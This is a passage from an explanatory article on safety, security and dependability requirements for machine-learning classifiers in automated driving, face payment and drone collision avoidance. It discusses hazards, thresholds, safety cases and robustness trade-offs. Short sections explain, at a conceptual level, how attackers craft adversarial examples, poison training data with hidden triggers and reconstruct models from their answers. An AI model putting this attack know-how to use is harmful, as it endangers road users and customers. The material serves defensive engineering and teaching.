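# Safety, security and dependability requirements for machine-learning classifiers in driving, face payment and aircraft collision avoidance

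## What is a safety-critical classifier, and where are they used?

A classifier is a function learned from examples that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. Given a camera image, it might return "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian". The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines a safety-critical system roughly as one whose failure can harm the people using it, the public or the environment. A classifier is safety-critical when it is part of such a system. Carmakers use such classifiers to recognise road users and traffic signs. Payment companies use them to recognise a customer by face. Aviation researchers have trained one to choose which way a drone should turn when another aircraft comes too close.

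### Training, testing and the threshold

Training starts from labelled examples, such as images each paired with the right answer. The classifier is usually a neural network, a formula with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. A training algorithm runs the examples through the formula, measures how wrong the answers are (the loss), adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats. Programmers don't write a description of a pedestrian for the classifier to use. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper by engineers from the aircraft, rail and car industries, stress that data determine how such a component behaves, whereas ordinary software follows written instructions.

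They also list three ways in which the learned function can differ from the correct one. The chosen family of formulas may contain nothing close enough to the correct function. The training examples are only a sample of the inputs the component will receive. The algorithm may also settle on parameters that are better than similar ones but not the best available.

Because of the sampling problem, engineers test on examples that were not used in training. A network can reach zero loss on its training images and still fail on new ones after release, as the National Academies point out, and the statistical guarantees that would limit such failures rest on assumptions that don't hold in practice. SMIRK, an emergency braking system for pedestrians that exists only in a driving simulator, is a useful example because its code, data and safety argument were published together. Borg, Henriksson and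 colleagues (2022) describe it in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. They divided the simulator's eight human figures among three data sets: one for development, one for the developers' own tests and one for a final test. The child and the road worker appeared only in the final test. Engineers from a company that had no part in building the network ran that test.

For each candidate pedestrian the network returns a score, and the engineers set a threshold above which the system treats the score as a "yes". Two kinds of error follow. A false positive is a report of a pedestrian who is not there; a false negative is a pedestrian missed. Take an invented test set of 1,000 images, 100 of which show a pedestrian, and try two thresholds on it:

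| Threshold | True positives (pedestrian found) | False negatives (pedestrian missed) | False positives (false alarm) | True negatives (correctly silent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90 | 10 | 18 | 882 |
| 0.3 | 97 | 3 | 60 | 840 |

Lowering the threshold raises recall, the share of real pedestrians that the classifier finds, from 90% to 97%. It also reduces precision, the share of its reports that are correct, from 83% (90 of 108) to 62% (97 of 157). This trade-off arises because some pedestrians in poor light score lower than some tree trunks, so with a threshold low enough to catch those pedestrians, the classifier also reports those tree trunks as pedestrians. Only a better classifier or more information about the scene can reduce both kinds of error at once. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here because it drops from 97.2% to 93.7% even though the classifier misses fewer people, and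 a classifier that never reported anyone would still score 90%.

Borg and colleagues set SMIRK's threshold at 0.448, a value they chose using 27,843 validation images to allow no more than one false positive per thousand images, with some margin. On the developers' test set, the same threshold gave about four false positives per thousand images within 80 metres, nearly all of them cones and spheres, which were absent from the training data. To handle this problem, the design has a second network that rejects images unlike those in training. In the final test, on 158,066 images within 80 metres, adding this network cut false positives from 330 to 23 but raised the number of missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972, so recall fell from 99.9% to 98.0%. The system still met all its numerical requirements.

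### From errors to hazards and requirements

Safety engineers start from hazards because a count of errors doesn't show what harm each error could do. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, defines a hazard as a system state or set of conditions that will lead to a loss when it coincides with worst-case surroundings. A car's failure to notice a person in its lane 30 metres ahead is a hazard, while the same error would probably do no harm if the person were standing well clear of the road.

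A workshop of automotive engineers identified and rated two hazards for SMIRK. Missing a pedestrian is the more severe, with a high risk of death, but the driver can still brake. "Ghost braking", an emergency stop for no reason, is somewhat less severe but can also kill, and the driver has almost no chance to counteract it. Lowering the detection threshold until the misses disappear would therefore be a mistake, because it would cause more ghost braking.

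A requirement is a testable statement of what the system or a component must do, or how well, under stated conditions. SMIRK's top requirement is that it brakes if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. This applies to the whole car, and nobody can test a network against it directly, so Borg and colleagues derived two narrower requirements from it. To brake when a collision is imminent, SMIRK must recognise pedestrians whenever the radar indicates a collision less than four seconds away. To avoid braking otherwise, it must reject input that does not resemble the training data. More detailed requirements set a miss rate of at most 7% within 50 metres, at most 0.1% false positives per image within 80 metres, a position error of at most 50 centimetres, and a speed of at least ten images per second. Another requirement limits runs of misses, because several missed frames in a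 row affect braking much more than one. In 99% of five-frame sequences, the network must miss a pedestrian in no more than one frame.

The team took its main accuracy target, 93%, from a worked example in published guidance on machine-learning safety, then checked that the figure was workable for SMIRK. This is a sensible way to build a demonstrator, but the target was not calculated from the number of deaths that a society would accept.

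In automated driving, the "stated conditions" in the definition of a requirement are called the operational design domain. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body, uses the wording of the car engineers' standard SAE J3016. It defines the domain as the operating conditions for which engineers have designed a driving system or feature, including limits of weather, place, time of day and type of road. SMIRK's domain covers only single-lane rural asphalt in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright. A person lying in the road falls outside it. Narrowing the domain makes safety easier to show but leaves more of the real world uncovered, which is tolerable only if the vehicle can detect when it has left the domain. Under guidance from the University of York, the vehicle must detect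 that the conditions no longer hold, and then hand control back to a driver or otherwise reach a safe state.

A safety case is the document that ties together hazards, requirements, conditions and test results. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* entry defines it as a structured argument, backed by a body of evidence, that makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid" case that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. SMIRK's safety case rests on 34 pieces of documentation and evidence, though it covers just one brake function and one pedestrian in good weather. The use of safety cases is spreading. On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global regulation for fully driverless vehicles, which Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes as built around a safety case.

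### Three uses

In automated driving, the system takes in a stream of camera images, often with radar or laser measurements, and outputs boxes around objects, each with a class (pedestrian, cyclist, stop sign) and a confidence score. If it misses a pedestrian, the car may hit them. If it brakes when nothing is there, it puts the people in the car and in the one behind at risk. If it misreads a sign, the car may travel at the wrong speed or go through a junction without stopping.

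The four-cell table above does not quite fit a road detector, which locates objects as well as classifying them. An image contains any number of places without a pedestrian, so true negatives have no meaningful count, and SMIRK's requirement therefore limits false positives per image. Whether a box is "right" is also a matter of degree. Borg and colleagues divide the area shared by the predicted and true boxes by the total area the two cover, and accept the prediction if the result is at least 0.5. A box around a real person with an overlap of 0.3 therefore counts as a false positive, although braking would be the correct response. Distant children with badly fitting boxes made up most of the false positives that remained within 80 metres in the final test. A correct detection may also fail to prevent a collision. In 25 simulated scenarios with a pedestrian on a collision course, SMIRK recognised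 the pedestrian at the first possible moment every time, but two scenarios still ended in a collision. In one, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, so no classifier could have helped much.

The National Academies list face recognition alongside automated vehicles among the fields that gained from deep learning. In face payment, the input is a picture of the customer from a phone or a shop terminal. A network turns the picture into a list of numbers, and the system compares that list with one stored when the customer enrolled. If the resulting similarity score is above a threshold, the system accepts the two faces as the same person. The only classes are "same" and "different", so the network needs no retraining when a new customer joins. Accepting a stranger is a false match, and the false match rate is the share of comparisons between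 two different people that end this way. A higher threshold lowers this rate but rejects more rightful customers, who then have to pay another way. After a false match, the account holder loses money, or the bank or shop does if it refunds the loss. Somebody profits from the error, and so has a reason to look for one. Theft of the stored face data is also a concern, because a customer cannot easily replace a face as they would a stolen password.

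The aviation example comes from ACAS X, a family of systems that warn aircraft of a coming collision and advise a manoeuvre. Its version for unmanned aircraft is called ACAS Xu. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trained a network for it whose input is seven numbers and no image at all: the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), its bearing, its heading, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, and the previous advice. The output is five scores, one for each possible advisory: clear of conflict, or a turn to the left or right at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. The system issues the advisory with the best score. There is no threshold to set, since the scores compete only with one another. (Here "best" means highest. In *Using Quantifier Elimination to Enhance the Safety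 Assurance of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), which analyses networks for the same system, the lowest score wins.)

Unlike those for the other two classifiers, the correct answers for this network already exist in a table, which engineers computed by optimisation and which holds a score for every advisory at 120 million combinations of the inputs. The table takes up more than two gigabytes, too much for certified avionics, so the network is used as a compressed approximation of it. The network makes an error whenever its advice differs from the table's. Such errors are easy to make because the best and second-best scores are close in many states, and a small numerical error can reverse their order. Some reversals would be harmless, but others could turn the drone towards the intruder or leave it flying straight on, endangering people aboard the other aircraft and on the ground. Needless alerts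 are less dangerous, but they disrupt the flight.

"Critical" means different things in the three industries. A wrong decision on the road or in the air can kill, while one in face payment harms money and privacy, not life. Face payment errors still fall under wider definitions of harm, since the National Academies and Thomas both count damage to property. Thomas also counts the failure of a mission, but neither names privacy. Even where lives are at stake, the degree of criticality varies. Many industries rate safety functions on four "safety integrity levels", and the National Academies suggest that traffic lights at a junction might need the lowest and an airliner's electronic flight controls the highest. The tolerable risk also depends on the use, so the same aircraft may face different limits in commercial and military service. A payment company can cover part of its risk with a budget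 for refunds, so its threshold is partly a commercial choice.

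## How do dependability, safety and security differ for a learned component?

Engineers settled the meanings of dependability, safety and security when computers ran only hand-written instructions. The standard account is *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), which defines a dependable system as one that can deliver service that people can justifiably trust. Since every real system sometimes fails, the paper adds a working criterion that failures must be no more frequent or severe than is acceptable.

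Dependability in this sense covers five attributes. Availability is readiness for correct service, and reliability is continuity of correct service. Safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and surroundings. Integrity is the absence of improper changes to the system, and maintainability means that people can repair and modify it. Security combines availability and integrity with confidentiality, the absence of unauthorised disclosure. Some of these attributes can fail without the classifier giving a wrong answer. For example, a payment terminal loses availability when it is out of order for a day, and a leak of customers' face data breaches confidentiality.

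### Where is the fault in a network whose code is correct?

Avižienis and colleagues explain breakdowns as a chain. A fault is the cause, an error is the resulting incorrect part of the system's internal state, and a failure is the event in which the system's service departs from what is correct. A fault can lie dormant for years until some input activates it. Laprie, in *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, calls the links activation, propagation and causation. Causation joins one chain to the next, because a component's failure is a fault in the larger system that contains it.

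Suppose a programmer types "less than" where a braking routine needs "less than or equal to". The mistyped comparison is the fault. It has no effect until the measured distance exactly equals the limit. The routine then stores the wrong decision (the error), and the car doesn't brake (the failure). An engineer who finds the line can remove the fault by correcting it.

SMIRK, the simulated emergency brake, mistook cones for pedestrians even though its code contained no wrong line and did the arithmetic exactly as its programmers intended. The error was the high score that a cone produced, and the network's failure was reporting a pedestrian. Without the second network, which rejects unfamiliar images, the car might have braked for no reason.

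The fault may lie in the parameters, since they turned the image of a cone into a high score. But no single parameter is wrong in the way a mistyped comparison is, and chance partly determines which inputs fail. Doran (2022), in *Security and Safety Aspects of AI in Industry Applications*, trained a network twice on the same set of handwritten digits, using software that picks the training examples and their order at random. The two networks had similar recognition rates but different sets of false positives. An engineer who retrains a network to fix one error should therefore expect new errors elsewhere and has to repeat the tests.

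The training data are a better candidate for the fault. SMIRK's training data contained no cones or spheres, and developers can add them. The requirements may also be at fault. Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* that, without a formal specification, a network may learn something other than what its designers wanted. Avižienis and colleagues allow for this by judging failure against what the system is for. If the written specification describes that purpose badly, the fault is in the specification.

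Learned components can also contain ordinary programming faults, so their code needs to be checked for correctness. Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019), in *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*, catalogued faults partly from interviews with 20 researchers and practitioners, then surveyed 21 other developers. For 13 of the 15 categories, at least half of the respondents had encountered an example.

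A wrong answer from a learned component may not point to a fault. In ordinary software, any difference between expected and actual output reveals a bug. A network's misclassification need not, according to *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023), because nobody can guarantee that a network classifies everything correctly. SMIRK's requirements tolerate some misses, so a single missed pedestrian does not breach them. In the terms used by Avižienis and colleagues, each miss is a service failure, and a dependability failure occurs only when service failures become more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. They also define a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, which leaves engineers some freedom in where to locate it. It makes sense to locate it in the data, the requirements or the training procedure, which engineers can change.

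Delseny and colleagues warn that the word "error" is easy to misunderstand. In machine-learning theory it means a gap between the learned function and the correct one, while in everyday use it means a wrong answer. Error rates and their formulas follow the machine-learning sense.

### Two usages and three formulas

Mohseni and colleagues, most of whom worked at the chip maker NVIDIA, separate the three words by level:

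| | Avižienis and colleagues | Mohseni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Dependability | Justified trust in a system's service, with safety as one part | Low prediction error of one learned component at test time |
| Safety | Absence of catastrophic consequences | Work on the whole system to minimise the risk from malfunctioning components |
| Security | Confidentiality, integrity and availability against unauthorised action | Protection of component and system against harm that adversaries cause |

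Avižienis and colleagues treat safety as part of dependability, so a system that keeps killing people cannot be dependable. Mohseni and colleagues instead make dependability one part of safety, which means a component can be highly dependable while the car around it is unsafe. Their notion of dependability is also narrower, because it doesn't cover maintainability or a terminal that is out of service.

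Attacks are the hardest to fit into these categories. Mohseni and colleagues separate safety hazards from security hazards by intent, and note that machine-learning researchers often use "safety" loosely to mean resistance to adversaries. Yet they also list adversarial error among the limits on dependability. Attacks are easier to place in the older scheme, where an attack is a malicious external fault and robustness is dependability with respect to external faults.

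The *Machine learning handbook* (2024) from ECSS, the body that writes European space standards, ranks the severity of failures separately for dependability and safety. It ranks the loss of a mission as "critical" for dependability and a temporarily disabling injury as "critical" for safety. One level lower, it lists major degradation of a mission under dependability and nothing under safety.

For a learned component the narrower meaning of dependability is practical, because engineers can measure it on the component alone. Write $h$ for the classifier, $x$ for an input, $y$ for its correct class and $D$ for the distribution of inputs in use. Dependability is then a low expected error:

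$$R(h)=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\,h(x)\neq y\,]$$

$R(h)$ is the probability that the classifier $h$ is wrong on an input drawn at random from $D$, the distribution of inputs in use. Nobody knows $D$ exactly, so engineers estimate $R(h)$ by the share of wrong answers on a test set. The estimate is good only if the test inputs also come from $D$ and there are enough of them.

Safety concerns the risk from the whole system:

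$$\text{Risk}=\sum_i p_i\,s_i$$

The sum runs over the hazards, $p_i$ is the probability that hazard $i$ leads to harm in, say, an hour of use, and $s_i$ is the severity of that harm. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (Zhao, 2026) takes the idea from ISO/IEC Guide 51, which defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk and treats risk as a combination of probability and severity. Multiplying the two is the simplest combination, but a rare catastrophe can add less to the sum than many small harms do. Avižienis and colleagues describe the usual remedy, setting a maximum acceptable probability for each level of severity.

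A classifier can make more errors and still pose less risk. In the earlier invented test of 1,000 images, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 removed 7 misses but added 42 false alarms. Wrong answers rose from 28 to 63, so the classifier became less dependable. The risk fell only if a miss does more than six times as much harm as a false alarm. That ratio depends on the car's speed, its brakes and the car behind, so testing the classifier alone cannot establish it.

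An attacker doesn't draw inputs at random. Let $A$ be the set of inputs, with their correct classes, that the attacker is able to produce. Security against wrong decisions depends on the worst error over that set:

$$W(h)=\max_{(x,y)\in A}\mathbf{1}[\,h(x)\neq y\,]$$

The bracket is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so a single bad input in $A$ makes $W(h)$ equal to 1. $W(h)$ therefore can't distinguish a network with one bad input from a network with many. To compare networks, researchers usually take each image in a test set, search for the most damaging change the attacker could make to it, and report the robust accuracy, which is the share of images still classified correctly. Neither measure covers data theft, which harms people even when the network gives no wrong answers.

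If a classifier is wrong on 1 input in 10,000, somebody who uses it twice a day would meet an error about once every 14 years. An attacker who tries one random input a second would need a little under three hours on average to find one that fails. With a copy of the network, the attacker could search faster and unobserved. If the attacker can reproduce that input, and the network always gives the same answer to it, the attack works every time. The expected error $R(h)$ is still 0.0001, but $W(h)$ is 1.

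Limiting attempts reduces an attacker's chance of success more than a slightly better network would. If a terminal locks after five tries, a random guesser has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of succeeding, but the lock doesn't stop an attacker who has already found a working input using a stolen copy of the network. For ordinary users, the number of errors also depends on how often the system makes decisions. A road camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 decisions an hour, and at the same error rate of 1 in 10,000, three or four of them would be wrong.

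### Natural and adversarial change

The expected error can rise without an attacker when the inputs in use drift away from those in training. Mohseni and colleagues call this increase distributional error. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the right answer for each input stays the same. Formally, $p_S(x)\neq p_T(x)$ but $p_S(y\mid x)=p_T(y\mid x)$, where $S$ stands for training and $T$ for use. Snow, dusk and image compression all cause covariate shift.

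In label shift, each class looks as it did before but becomes more or less common. This can do damage even when the network's error rates for each class match those in testing. At a threshold of 0.5, the hypothetical pedestrian classifier found 90% of pedestrians and raised a false alarm on 2% of the other images. One image in ten showed a pedestrian. If only one in a thousand does, then 100,000 images contain 100 pedestrians, and the classifier finds 90 of them and raises 1,998 false alarms. Precision falls from 83% to about 4%.

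Some inputs belong to no class in the training data. Mohseni and colleagues recommend that the system detect these "out-of-distribution" inputs and withhold an answer, as SMIRK does with its second network.

An adversarial change is one that somebody chooses because it produces a wrong answer. The altered input is called an adversarial example, and it may look the same as the original to a person. A common method uses the same mathematics as training but changes the image instead of the network's parameters. An attacker with a copy of the network calculates how the loss responds to each pixel and adjusts the pixels to increase it. Some defences only make this calculation fail, and Mohseni and colleagues warn that they give a false sense of robustness. Attackers have also made adversarial changes to real objects by attaching printed patches.

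Researchers often reduce the problem to local robustness. A classifier is locally robust at an input $x$ if

$$h(x')=h(x)\quad\text{for every } x' \text{ with } \|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon$$

This means the class stays the same for every input within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$. One common distance, $\ell_\infty$, is the largest change to any single colour value in the image. With $\varepsilon=8/255$, each value may change by up to 8 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest. Another, $\ell_2$, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so bounding it limits the overall change to the image.

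The definition is exact, which makes it attractive for proofs, but it doesn't require the answer at $x$ to be correct, so a classifier that always returns "no pedestrian" is locally robust everywhere. It also applies to one input at a time, so robustness at every test image doesn't carry over to images outside the test set. Stickers and thick snow fall outside a small $\ell_\infty$ distance because they change pixels by a large amount, even if a sticker changes only a few. A useful classifier can't be locally robust everywhere, because nearly identical inputs on either side of a decision boundary need different answers. The collision-avoidance network, for example, must switch from "turn left" to "turn right" somewhere. The researcher also chooses $\varepsilon$, and attackers have no reason to stay within it.

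### Attacks on training data and stored data

Attackers can also tamper with the training examples before the classifier goes into use, for instance by mislabelling some of them or changing how many there are of each class. This is called data poisoning, and it may make the classifier worse in general or give it a hidden weakness. A network with a "neural Trojan" behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in the input. Avižienis and colleagues would class this as a malicious development fault that stays dormant until the trigger activates it. Testing without the trigger doesn't reveal the fault, so the estimated error can be very low. In 2022, Doran reported knowing of no public data set with even primitive protection against manipulation.

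After release, an attacker's targets include the stored parameters, the threshold and, in face payment, the enrolled faces. Altering them damages integrity. For example, Zhao describes an attacker who bypasses the signature check on a car's wireless software updates and installs one that changes a perception threshold. Reading the targets damages confidentiality, and an attacker may not need access to the files. Doran describes attacks that reconstruct a model's parameters from its answers to many queries, and others that expose records from its training data. A reconstructed copy of the model makes adversarial examples easier to find.

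Signatures and encryption protect files well, but they don't protect a classifier from a sticker on a road sign, because the altered image arrives through the camera like any other.

### Four hard cases

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish safety from security by intent. Suppose snow and a sticker each hide part of a stop sign and produce the same camera image. The network gives the same wrong answer in both cases, and the car creates the same hazard. The sticker is a security problem only if somebody put it there to mislead cars. If a shop put it up as an advertisement, it is a safety problem, as the snow is.

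Intent changes what evidence an engineer can use. Snowfall records give a rough estimate of how often snow will cover signs, and a test set can include snowy signs in proportion. Engineers have no comparable way to estimate how often somebody will use a sticker to fool the classifier, and a person who finds a design that works can put it on every sign in town. The defence may still be the same in both cases, such as a map of where the car should expect stop signs.

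If a face-payment terminal charges one identical twin for the other's purchase, the false match is an ordinary error if it was accidental and fraud if the twin making the purchase intended it. In either case nobody has altered the input, so there is no adversarial example and local robustness is irrelevant. The network may not be at fault either, if the two faces look too alike in the image for any network to tell them apart. The fault then lies in a specification that treats a face as sufficient proof of identity, and requiring a PIN would address both the mistake and the fraud.

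A system can be unsafe even when its classifier is dependable. In simulation, SMIRK had two collisions with pedestrians it had recognised promptly. A classifier's average error also doesn't show which cases it gets wrong. A classifier that is wrong once in 10,000 images has a very low expected error, but if all its errors involve people in wheelchairs, the car is unsafe for wheelchair users crossing in front of it.

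Conversely, a system can be safe even if its classifier is poor. A shuttle with a bad pedestrian classifier could be safe if it never exceeded walking pace and stopped whenever a laser scanner measured anything within two metres. The ECSS handbook calls this a safety cage, a set of rules that cuts off every path to a catastrophic state and treats the learned part as a black box. The handbook warns against making the rules so strict that the learned function is no longer useful. This shuttle would stop for every cardboard box. Avižienis and colleagues list availability and safety among the attributes that can conflict, and an attacker could exploit that conflict here by leaving boxes in the road.

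The handbook also recommends not using one learned component to compensate for another's failures, because both may fail from the same cause. SMIRK's second network goes against that advice.

### What robustness costs in ordinary accuracy

The best-known defence against adversarial examples is adversarial training. At each step, the training algorithm creates altered images that fool the current network and trains on them. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured how much accuracy is lost on unaltered images as a result. The study covers 186 robust networks from a public leaderboard, which tests each one with the same four attack methods. For nearly all of them, Bunzel looked up the accuracy of an ordinarily trained network of the same or a similar design. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

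| Images and permitted change | Robust networks | Mean accuracy, unaltered images | Mean accuracy under attack | Mean difference from ordinary training (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ up to 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ up to 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | −3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ up to 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −17.5 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ up to 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | −8.5 |

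About half of the comparisons use an ordinary network of similar design because nobody had published an accuracy figure for the exact one. With exact matches only, the robust networks are still 4.0 to 14.0 points less accurate, so loose matching does not explain the loss. Two robust networks beat their ordinary counterparts, by 0.4 of a point each. On ImageNet, the robust networks of 2019 averaged 25 points below the best ordinary network of their time, while those of 2024 averaged just under 14 points below. The leaderboard has no entries newer than 2024, and the ordinary accuracies come from publications with different training recipes, so the figures are better treated as estimates than as exact values.

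Newer methods recover some of the ordinary accuracy that networks lose when trained to resist attack, but the amount varies. *Generalist++* (2025) raised the ordinary accuracy of a robust ImageNet network from 64.0% to 65.5% and its accuracy under attack by 0.9 points. On a larger network, ordinary accuracy rose by only 0.2 points.

*Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) reports a larger reduction in lost accuracy. Place recognition means finding where a camera is by comparing its image with stored ones, which is closer to face payment than sorting photographs into classes is. The unmodified networks had no robustness. The new method reached 47.3% and 55.3% correct under attack on two networks, while ordinary accuracy fell by 4.6 and 4.7 points. Plain adversarial training overtook those scores only after its ordinary accuracy had fallen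 by 14.3 and 13.0 points.

Bunzel cites theoretical arguments that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy is inherent, and other arguments that better definitions or training can reconcile the two. The measurements fit either view, because the loss of accuracy shrinks every few years but hasn't reached zero. Making a classifier robust to small pixel changes still lowers its ordinary accuracy, usually by several points.

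Whether robustness is worth the lost accuracy depends on how often attacks occur. The most robust CIFAR-10 network in Bunzel's comparison classifies 93.6% of unaltered images and 75.3% of attacked ones correctly. The best ordinary network reaches 99.5% on unaltered images. If it fails on every attacked image, the robust network makes fewer mistakes overall only when attackers alter more than about 7% of all inputs. Attackers will hardly ever alter that many of a road camera's images. But this calculation weights all mistakes equally, even though an attacker can choose when to cause one and whom to target. It also doesn't cover conditions such as snow, and Bunzel notes that results for corrupted images or shifted data may differ from those for attacks.

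### One analysis or two?

Lin and colleagues argue for separate methods with an example from communications. Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line and adds a checksum, a short number computed from the message, so that Bob can detect accidental corruption. The checksum is useless against an attacker, because anyone who alters the message can compute a new one. To detect deliberate changes, Alice and Bob need an authentication code, which depends on a secret key they share. Much the same is true of classifiers. A large random test gives an error rate but may never include the input an attacker would find, and a successful attack gives no estimate of how often ordinary users meet an error.

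Safety and security should be analysed together because a security breach can make a system unsafe. In Zhao's example, a car's safety case claims protection against every identified hazard, and the malicious software update invalidates that claim even though the original hazard analysis had no flaw. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. Zhao argues that reviewers who read only of an "*anquan* problem" may ask whether the hazard analysis is complete and never ask for evidence about signatures and suppliers. Safety features such as remote diagnosis and emergency maintenance passwords can also weaken security by giving attackers new ways in.

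Design choices also link safety and security. A security team working alone might welcome adversarial training, while a safety team might reject it because it causes extra errors on ordinary roads. Whoever decides needs to weigh the security gain against those errors. Lin and colleagues insist on distinguishing safety from security, but they identify this trade-off and want the two considered together throughout a system's life.

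The positions are therefore closer than they sound. Zhao favours a framework by Johnson and Kelly in which safety and security teams keep their own methods and exchange information at agreed points. This seems right for a learned component. The teams can share one list of hazards, keep the random tests apart from the search for worst cases, and repeat both whenever somebody retrains the network. Support for this approach comes more from argument and worked examples than from measurement. Zhao cites a recent review which found that most studies look at how security affects safety, and that models of influence in both directions are still lacking.

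## How can requirements be written for a concept nobody can fully define?

Engineers who write car software normally turn requirements into code in steps small enough to check. Under ISO 26262, the main standard for functional safety in cars, they list hazards, set a safety goal for each one, and refine the goals into requirements for the system, then for its software, and finally for individual units of code. At each step somebody verifies the new description against the one above it. A reviewer can then trace any unit of code back to the hazard it helps to control.

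The method depends on complete requirements. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) estimates how many of the standard's recommended software checks remain usable for a learned component. Without a specification, about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods remain usable. If there is a specification but nobody can interpret the network, 97% of the testing methods remain usable but only 26% of the verification methods, because reviewers can't inspect the logic. Both figures give more weight to the checks that the standard recommends more strongly. A neural network that detects pedestrians lacks a specification and is also impossible to interpret.

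Delseny and colleagues show how hard it is to define "pedestrian". Merriam-Webster's definition, "a person going on foot", excludes anyone in a wheelchair. Replacing "pedestrian" with "person" comes closer to what the engineers want, but it also includes the drivers of other cars. Neither word helps a programmer, because the component receives pixel values and no known rule connects those to "person". The collision-avoidance network avoids this problem because its table already contains the right scores.

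### The training set as a specification

When no rule is available, engineers have to define what the component should do through examples. *Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification* (2020) treats a data set as an "enumerated" version of the specification, in which each pair of image and label gives the correct answer for one input. Somebody must therefore check every pair against the intended function before training.

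Salay and Czarnecki argue that a training set can't replace a specification. A rule such as "no pedestrian is over eight feet tall" applies to infinitely many images, whereas a million labelled images give the correct answer only for those images. Dangerous situations are also rare, so a training set will probably contain few of them.

Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, propose treating the test data as the requirements specification, which developer and customer agree on at the start, and the training data as part of the design, which developers may change freely to pass the test. In their illustration, fine days make up 40% of the test data, fine nights 30%, rainy days 20% and rainy nights 10%. The network must recognise 90% of pedestrians and 80% of vehicles by day, and 85% of each at night. A customer can dispute these numbers before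 anyone trains a network. But the specification becomes harder to write as conditions are added, because each yes-or-no condition doubles the number of combinations. Light and rain give four, ten conditions would give 1,024, and a catalogue of computer vision risks that the paper cites has 1,469 entries.

Labels are another problem, because each one records somebody's idea of the concept. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025), a survey from the University of York, describes an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, only 81% of their second labels matched their first. A labelling tool that made people structure their decisions improved consistency. Sorting web pages is probably a vaguer task than spotting people in a street, so the 81% figure shouldn't be applied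 to pedestrians.

Experts have the same difficulty. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) cites a study of labels from three retinal specialists. The same model had 30% fewer errors when the specialists settled their disagreements by adjudication instead of by majority vote. Some of the model's apparent errors therefore came from how the labels were settled.

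### Six groups of difficulties

Shahbeigi and Hawkins sort the obstacles to writing safety requirements for learned components into six groups. The first, specification, covers the undefined concept and its inconsistent labels. The second, variability, covers weather, light and context, since missing a speed-limit sign matters more on a busy motorway than on an empty one. The third is traceability, because each retraining changes the component's behaviour while the written requirements stay the same. The fourth is data requirements, which use words such as "complete" that mean little without something to compare the data with. The fifth is demand from customers and regulators for new properties, such as explanations and fairness. The sixth is safety metrics, since high recall does not by itself make a system safe.

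Overall, they judge that "little work" has tried to derive such requirements systematically and link them to the requirements of the whole system. They found hardly any concrete solutions for traceability, and much of the research that joins requirements to machine learning is about using AI to manage ordinary requirements documents. They also argue that solving one difficulty alone will achieve little, because vague concepts lead to inconsistent labels, which lead to unreliable networks. That seems plausible, but they didn't measure it. Hawkins also co-wrote three of the proposals below (SACE, AMLAS and a study of pedestrian crossings), so the survey is partly a review of the group's own work, though it does criticise AMLAS.

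### Partial specification

Salay and Czarnecki begin by asking whether the component has to be learned at all. Nobody can completely specify "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres", but programmers can implement "detect obstacles within 10 metres" with radar or laser measurements and ordinary signal processing. If the aim is to avoid collisions, the obstacle requirement is enough, since every pedestrian is an obstacle, unless the car must choose which of two obstacles to hit or the planner needs to know which obstacles might suddenly change direction.

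Where learning is unavoidable, engineers write down the strongest statements they can that must hold for every input. For a classifier $F$ and an image $I$, two of these are

$$I \models C_{\text{suf}} \;\Rightarrow\; F(I)=\text{yes} \qquad\qquad F(I)=\text{yes} \;\Rightarrow\; I \models C_{\text{nec}}$$

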